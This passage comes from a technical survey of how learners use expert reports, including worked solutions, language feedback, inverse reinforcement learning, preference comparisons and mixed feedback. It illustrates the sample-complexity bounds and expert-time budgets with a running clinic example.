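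At one extreme, the steps may be unrelated to the answer. If the doctor records billing codes that follow a separate rule, a rival can match the codes perfectly and still get the treatments wrong, so the codes don't help. At the other extreme, every solution reveals the entire rule, as with the checklist. I(ε) is then infinite, and one example is enough.

A worked solution can also replace far more answers than it has steps. If a rival gives the wrong answer for one patient in 1,000 but makes a wrong step for half of all patients, I(π*, π) is about 0.69, and a worked solution is nearly 700 times as useful as an answer for ruling out the rival.

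Altabaa and colleagues saw an effect of this size in simulations with small automata, machines that read a string of symbols, move from state to state and then accept or reject the string. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that showing the states would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 600, and the observed factor was between 100 and 1,000. Most of the information came from the earlier states. In a second task, where each new bit depended on a weighted sum of the previous eight, the predicted factor was 6 and the observed one was about 5.

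Whether such savings are worthwhile depends on how long the explanations take. If an answer with reasons takes about six times as long as an answer alone, as in PERSONAJUDGE, a fivefold reduction in examples would save no time, but a hundredfold reduction would.

The paper also proves a lower bound. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) worked solutions, there is a chance of at least δ that some rule with an error rate of at least ε still fits every example the learner has seen. For the list of 20 patients and δ = 0.05, this gives three examples, far below 224, because the bound doesn't depend on the size of the class. It supports the dependence on I(ε) but doesn't determine how many examples the clinic needs.

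An expert's explanations can help a learner even if she decides by habit and justifies herself afterwards, as long as some rule in the class produces both her explanations and her answers. If no rule can reproduce the explanations, they can do harm. Suppose the doctor's explanations always mention how the patient's voice sounded, which isn't in the file. Every rule then gets every worked solution wrong, so a learner that tries to match the whole solution can't tell good rules from bad ones. It would do better to learn from the answers alone.

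### Written feedback

Finally, the expert may comment on the learner's attempt in ordinary language, for instance by writing that the dose at the third visit was too high. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees such comments but no rewards. Each of the learner's hypotheses is a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine the reward of every action. After each comment, a *verifier* gives every hypothesis a penalty between 0 and 1, which is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the comment.

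The difficulty of the problem depends on its *transfer eluder dimension*, which adapts the eluder dimension from the section on preferences to a learner that fits comments instead of rewards. An action counts as a surprise if two hypotheses that the earlier comments barely distinguish still predict clearly different rewards for it. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is a surprise.

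Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics problem that has one correct solution. The equivalent in the long clinic is a patient who recovers only if all 20 treatments, each chosen from ten options, are right. The table shows the order of the transfer eluder dimension for |A| options at each of H steps, and the most failed attempts a careful learner would need in the clinic.

| Feedback on each attempt | Dimension | Failed attempts |
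|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | \|A\|^H | about 10^20 |
| Which step is the first mistake | \|A\|H | 180 |
| The right choice for the first mistake | H | 20 |
| All the right steps | 1 | 1 |

If the learner finds out only whether the patient recovered, each failure rules out one of the 10^20 possible sequences. If the expert names the first wrong step, the learner can work out the treatments in order, with at most nine failures per step. If she also gives the right treatment for that step, there is at most one failure per step. This last report is a partial correction, and because the correct list of treatments never changes, the limit would be 20 failures whichever mistake she corrected.

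The exponential saving comes from what the comments contain, so a number from 1 to 20 identifying the first mistake would work just as well as words. Comments can be useless, and for random text the dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that feedback is never harder to learn from than rewards if the verifier can use it to distinguish any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps the hypotheses that fit the comments best. If one action is optimal under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under the most optimistic hypothesis. Over n attempts, the total loss is at most of order

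n^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √D,

up to logarithmic factors, where D is the transfer eluder dimension and N is the number of meaningfully different hypotheses. With constants set to one, this would require about 3 billion attempts to bring the average loss down to 0.05 when the expert corrects the first mistake. Since 20 failures are enough in that case, the general bound is of little use for estimating how much feedback the clinic needs.

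The guarantee also requires that the verifier, applied to the expert's comments, give the true hypothesis the lowest penalty on average. Individual comments may be wrong, so an expert who occasionally names the wrong visit can meet this condition, but one who always blames the third visit can't. Even if the expert is truthful, a verifier that consistently takes "too high" to mean "too low" will lead the learner to discard the true hypothesis, and more comments will only make it more confident in a wrong one. The learner must also know which rewards each hypothesis implies.

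In the practical version of HELiX, a language model proposes the hypotheses, checks them against the comments and scores the possible actions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this version collected more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model did when it reasoned to a single action each turn. Xu and colleagues caution that the method relies on the model to choose good actions, score them fairly and propose varied hypotheses that fit the earlier comments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee any of these.

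## Combining several kinds of report

Most of the methods so far use one kind of report. Warm Stagger combines recorded episodes with requested labels, but both show only which treatment the expert would choose, and for some purposes no number of such reports is enough.

### Two reward tables with the same best treatment

Suppose that every patient type in the one-decision clinic responds to the treatments in the same way, and that two tables of benefits are possible.

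| Treatment | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Any other | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Treatment 4 is best in both tables, so an expert who never errs gives the same best-action reports under either. If the manufacturer withdraws treatment 4, the best replacement is treatment 7 under table A and treatment 2 under table B. A learner can't tell the tables apart from these reports, even with a million of them, and if it picks the wrong replacement it loses 0.5 per decision, ten times what the clinic tolerates.

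One error-free comparison of treatments 7 and 2 rules out one of the tables. But such comparisons don't measure how large the benefits are. If the clinic has only one dose of a drug that two patients need, it has to know which patient would gain more. A ranking of each patient's treatments doesn't contain this information, but accurate ratings do.

Some kinds of report narrow the possible treatment values much more than others. If a patient type has ten treatments and every set of values between 0 and 1 is equally likely, knowing the best treatment leaves a tenth of those sets. A complete ranking leaves one in 10!, or about one in 3.6 million. Rating all ten treatments to within 0.05 leaves at most one in 10 billion.

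### Estimating the set of possible rewards

Researchers call the problem of working out a reward from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Ng and Russell introduced this idea implicitly in 2000. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use a formula from a 2021 paper by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues that describes every member of the set:

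r(s, a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a).

Here V(s) is the total reward the expert earns from condition s onwards, and s′ is the next condition. A reward t visits later counts γ^t times as much, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, these weights add up to 20, so the problem is comparable to the long clinic. The last term, ζ(s, a), is the loss from giving treatment a once and then following the expert. It is zero for the treatments she gives and can be any non-negative number for the others, as long as all rewards stay between 0 and 1.

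The one-decision clinic has no next condition, and tables A and B differ only in ζ. The set also contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it.

According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), the 2021 paper also proved the first upper bound on the number of samples a learner needs to estimate this set. For episodes of H decisions, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that every method needs at least on the order of

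H³|S||A|(log(1/δ) + |S|)/ε²

samples in the worst case. Sampling every combination of condition and treatment equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Each sample comes from a simulator that can start a patient in any condition, give any treatment and return the next condition.

Poiani and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for discounted rewards, with 1/(1 − γ)² in place of H³. Their ε is the *Hausdorff distance* between the true and estimated sets, which is the largest distance from any reward function in either set to the nearest one in the other. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.05 and the constant set to one for illustration, the clinic needs about 16 billion samples.

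Almost all of this effort goes into learning the effects of the treatments. The set depends only on those effects and the expert's policy, so if the clinic already knew the effects, 100 best-action reports from a deterministic expert would determine the set exactly. Even a perfect estimate of the set would still contain both table A and table B.

### What imperfect experts add

Poiani and colleagues show that a second, less skilled expert can shrink the set. Suppose a junior doctor always gives treatment 7, and the clinic knows that her patients do at most 0.1 worse than the senior doctor's. Treatment 7 is then worth at least 0.8, which rules out table B. A junior doctor who copied the senior one would add nothing, and neither would one whose results might be arbitrarily bad. The new information comes from the 0.1 limit on the difference in value, which the clinic must know in advance.

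The limit also becomes weaker if the junior doctor varies her choices. If she gives treatment 7 to only a fifth of patients and treatment 4 to the rest, an average loss of 0.1 allows treatment 7 to be up to 0.5 worse. The learner must then estimate how often she gives each treatment. Let ξ be the limit on her loss and π_min the smallest probability with which she gives any treatment she uses. If q = ξ/π_min is below 1, the learner needs at least on the order of

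q²|S| log(1/δ)/(ε²π_min)

reports from her in the worst case. With ξ = 0.1, π_min = 0.2 and the constant set to one, this is 150,000 reports.

Even a single expert reveals more about the reward if she sometimes makes mistakes, provided that she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that she chooses treatment a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the treatment's long-run value if the best policy follows and β measures her reliability. With β = 10, table A implies that she gives treatment 4 to 73% of patients, treatment 7 to 27% and treatment 2 to fewer than 1%. Table B swaps the figures for treatments 7 and 2, so a few visits are usually enough to tell the tables apart. This would be impossible if she always chose the best treatment,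 because that is treatment 4 in both tables.

Their learner starts with a probability distribution over reward functions, knows β and the effects of the treatments, and chooses where the expert should demonstrate next. It can choose the state where her answer should reveal most about the reward, or most about whether its own current choices are good enough. In the clinic, a learner with the second aim would stop asking once it was sure that treatment 4 was best, but a learner that also had to prepare for treatment 4 being withdrawn would need to continue.

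Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average number of reports needed for the second aim. Until the learner is confident in a policy, there is some state where the expert's choice is expected to provide at least a fixed amount of information. The limit is the learner's initial uncertainty, which is finite, divided by this amount. For the one-decision clinic with β = 10, the proven constants give a limit of about 37 trillion reports.

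In experiments, the learner needed far fewer reports. On a grid of 100 squares with random rewards and two possible starting squares, a version that gave more weight to frequently visited squares found an optimal policy within 50 single-action reports. On another grid, an older method requested demonstrations wherever the expert's action was hardest to predict. It kept requesting them for a "jail" square where all actions were equally bad, and learned nothing. Both new methods found an optimal policy there within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs. On a third grid, where every square could be the start, the new methods did about as well as a 2018 method that requests demonstrations where the learner risks losing the most.

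### Demonstrations and comparisons in one program

Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, combine demonstrations and comparisons by turning both into linear constraints on the reward. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of visits at which the expert's patients are in condition s and receive treatment a. Her policy is optimal under a reward r if there is a function v such that

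v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ·E[v(s′)] for every s and a,

(1 − γ)·E[v(s₁)] = Σ r(s, a)d(s, a).

The first line ensures that no policy can earn more than v(s) from condition s. The second, where s₁ is a patient's initial condition, requires the expert to earn exactly this maximum. Both lines are linear in r and v, so standard software can search the whole set of possible rewards efficiently. Because the clinic knows d and the treatment effects only from its files, the method allows a small gap between the two sides of the equation.

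With N demonstrations, any reward in the estimated set makes the expert optimal to within an average loss per decision of order B√(|S||A|/N). This guarantee covers only policies that use each combination of condition and treatment at most about B times as often as she does. With B = 2, δ = 0.05 and the proven constants, this loss term falls to 0.05 at about 12 million demonstrations. The full bound also includes the term (1 + B)γ^H, which is about 1.1 for records of 20 visits and γ = 0.95, so the guarantee is useless for the long clinic unless the records are several times longer.

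A reward that is zero everywhere satisfies all these constraints. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the gap between the expert and a deliberately poor policy, such as one that picks treatments at random. But their method for demonstrations assigns zero to every treatment absent from the files, so treatments 7 and 2 still get the same reward.

A comparison can separate them. For each pair of episodes, the method adds the constraint

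(total reward of the rejected episode) − (total reward of the preferred one) ≤ ε_r.

If ε_r is −0.1, the preferred episode must be at least 0.1 better. When the expert prefers treatment 7 to treatment 2, this constraint removes table B as well as the reward of zero. The constraint doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model or any other formula for her errors. Kim and colleagues give an example in which their method finds the best policy but a pessimistic learner that assumes such a formula doesn't.

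However, the method is sensitive to individual mistakes. Suppose table A is correct but the expert once mistakenly prefers treatment 2 to treatment 7. Table A satisfies the resulting constraint only if ε_r is at least 0.5, and at that setting table B also satisfies all her correct answers. No number of further correct answers can then rule out table B. A learner that followed the majority would soon recover from a single mistake.

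Kim and colleagues also state that after N_q comparisons, a new comparison violates its constraint with probability at most √(log(1/δ)/(2N_q)). This bound would be 5% after about 600 comparisons, regardless of the number of conditions and treatments. But it can't hold for every reward that fits the data. In a clinic with 10,000 equally common patient types and two treatments for each, 600 comparisons leave at least 94% of types unseen. A reward table can fit all 600 answers and be wrong about every unseen type. The bound holds for a reward that the learner chose before seeing the comparisons. If the learner can instead choose any reward that fits error-free comparisons, standard learning theory suggests that it needs on the order of |S||A|/0.05 comparisons, or 20,000 for the one-decision clinic.

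### Rewards that fit every preference

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study how to find a *compatible* reward, which correctly predicts the expert's preference between any two episodes, including ones that no sensible policy would produce. This is more demanding than finding the best policy, because the one-decision learner has to rank all 1,000 combinations of patient type and treatment in a single order, instead of finding the best treatment for each type. The table gives their lower bounds, with the constant in the second row set to one for illustration.

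| Expert's reports | Lower bound | One decision | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons, all chosen in advance | H\|S\|\|A\|(\|S\|\|A\| − 1)/2 | 499,500 | 10 million |
| Error-free comparisons, chosen one at a time | H\|S\|\|A\| log2(\|S\|\|A\|) | 10,000 | 199,000 |
| Exact probability of each preference | H(\|S\|\|A\| − 1) | 999 | 19,980 |

In contrast, 900 well-chosen comparisons were enough to find the best treatments in the one-decision clinic. Asking in advance takes so many comparisons because even one missing pair can turn out to be neighbours in the order, and no other comparison can show which of them ranks higher. Drago and colleagues prove that omitting a necessary comparison can cause an error as large as the whole range of rewards, because the order of two combinations doesn't limit the difference between their rewards.

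For an expert whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learner has to estimate each probability from repeated comparisons. Drago and colleagues arrange the combinations in a chain and compare each with the next. They prefer a chain in which neighbours have similar rewards, since lopsided answers make it hard to measure the size of a difference. Their algorithm finds a nearly ideal chain by trying all pairs and discarding the most lopsided. The total number of comparisons is at most of order

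|S|⁴|A|⁴H log(1/δ)/(ε²V²),

where V is the smallest value of P(1 − P) along the best chain and P is the probability of a preference. V is at most 1/4. With V at this maximum and constants set to one, the one-decision clinic would need about 2 × 10^16 comparisons.

A direct calculation gives a much lower figure. If the errors in a chain of 999 links are independent, the clinic needs about 1.6 billion comparisons to measure the difference between the chain's two ends with a standard error of 0.05. If the clinic instead compares every combination with the same reference treatment, about 4 million comparisons in total give the same precision for any two combinations, because rewards in the one-decision clinic differ by at most 1. Chains of similar combinations become worthwhile when rewards cover a wide range.

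### Experiments with six kinds of report

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tests several kinds of report on the same tasks. The researchers simulated six:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations
- corrections
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such descriptions

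The ten environments were six simulated walking or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. For each kind of report, a program generated 10,000 examples from the true reward. Most covered 50 consecutive steps, while descriptions covered single steps. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of report and used each model to train a policy.

Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally led to the best policies, although demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. Ordinary comparisons had no consistent advantage. In three environments, some kinds of report produced policies as good as the expert's. In others, including the swimming robot, all six kinds led to much worse policies than training on the true reward did.

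These results don't show that descriptions are the best use of an expert's time. Each simulated description contained the true average reward of a group of situations, which few people could supply. It also assigned this reward to a single step, while a rating of 50 steps left the learner to work out which steps mattered.

The researchers added noise in proportion to the range of the rewards or ratings. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, the error in a rating has a standard deviation of about one point. Descriptions were the most robust to noise, while the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Moderate noise sometimes improved the policies trained on corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise reduced the influence of nearly equal pairs on the reward model.

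A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy. For a simulated humanoid, models with low correlations still produced policies close to the expert's. This is consistent with the theory of feasible rewards, since very different reward functions can have the same optimal policy.

Combining all six kinds had mixed results. The researchers averaged the predictions of the six reward models, or gave more weight to those with less uncertain predictions. For the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind. For the walking robot Walker2d, it did no better than the average of the single kinds. In theory, averaging is safe if every model is exactly feasible, because a policy that is optimal under two rewards is also optimal under their average. But a model with large errors can outweigh several accurate ones.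 Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some of the report types works better than combining all six.

### Recommending actions or penalising them

*Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) compares two ways to use an expert during trial and error. The learner asks for help only when its policy is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its action probabilities. The expert then either recommends an action, which the learner takes, or imposes a penalty if the learner chooses an action she wouldn't recommend. In both cases the learner also sees the ordinary reward.

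In tests on three labelling datasets, learners with either kind of help did better than two existing methods, while consulting the expert in fewer than 30% of training steps. Seraj and colleagues' detailed results don't fully support their conclusion that recommendations generally work better than penalties when the expert is accurate. The table shows the average total loss on the Delicious dataset for a learner using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

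| Expert's accuracy | Recommendations | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 111 | 101 |
| 40% | 134 | 119 |
| 60% | 175 | 127 |
| 80% | 137 | 140 |

Penalties led to a lower loss at the first three levels, but the difference at 80% was within the margin of error. On the other two datasets, the two kinds of help mostly gave similar results.

The learner did best with the least accurate expert, which is also surprising. Seraj and colleagues suggest that accurate advice discourages exploration, while poor advice makes the learner try more actions. But they chose the entropy threshold that gave the best performance in each case, so the learners may have asked different numbers of questions. We therefore can't tell from these results which kind of help achieves more per report.

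### A worked budget

A clinic that has to choose between two kinds of report can multiply the number it needs of each by the cost of one report. Suppose n₁ reports of one kind would be enough at a price of p₁ each, and so would n₂ of another at p₂. If the reports are independent and interchangeable, a mixture that meets a share x of the requirement with the first kind costs

x·p₁n₁ + (1 − x)·p₂n₂.

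This is linear in x, so the cheapest plan uses only one kind of report. A mixture is worthwhile if the cheaper kind is in limited supply, as with existing files, or if the two kinds answer different questions.

Suppose the clinic's best treatments become scarce. For each patient type, the clinic wants to estimate how much patients would lose by getting the second-best treatment instead, with a standard error of 0.05. Best-action reports can identify both treatments if the expert names the best one and then the best of the other nine, but they can't measure the difference between the two. Ratings can measure it, but rating all ten treatments wastes time on the eight that aren't being compared.

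The next table assumes that rating errors have a standard deviation of 1 and that best-action reports are always correct. The available timings come from other tasks, so the table also assumes that a rating takes 7 seconds, as in the age-guessing task, and that a best-action report takes about 10 seconds, as estimated from the word task.

| Plan | Reports | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Best-action reports only | Any number | Cannot measure the difference |
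| Ratings of all ten treatments | 800,000 ratings | 1,556 hours |
| Two best-action reports per type, then ratings of those two treatments | 200 best-action reports and 160,000 ratings | 312 hours |

The mixture takes a fifth of the time because 200 quick reports make 640,000 ratings unnecessary. The advantage would be smaller if the ratings-only learner stopped rating poor treatments early, but the advantage doesn't depend on an unknown constant, because both plans use 800 ratings for every treatment they measure.

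Theoretical bounds are a less reliable way to compare kinds of report. With constants set to one, the earlier bounds gave 400,000 ratings or 10 million comparisons to estimate all 1,000 benefits. At 7 seconds per rating and 6 per comparison, the ratings would take about 780 hours and the comparisons 16,700, so comparisons appear to take 21 times as long. But the direct calculation for ten nearly equal treatments found that 1.8 comparisons were as informative as one rating. By that estimate, comparisons take only about 1.5 times as long.

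A ratio of 21 between two bounds is therefore too small to settle the choice. Using the proven constants and a failure probability of 5% multiplied the required number of demonstrations by about 8 for log-loss cloning and about 22 for the algorithm that learns from many correct answers. A much larger gap can settle the choice, as it does for noisy experts and episodes of 200 decisions, where the bounds were 8.9 trillion episodes for cloning and 5,800 for NAILGUN. Under these bounds, interaction would remain far cheaper even if the constants were wrong by a factor of 100 and a requested label cost 1,000 times as much as a recorded one.
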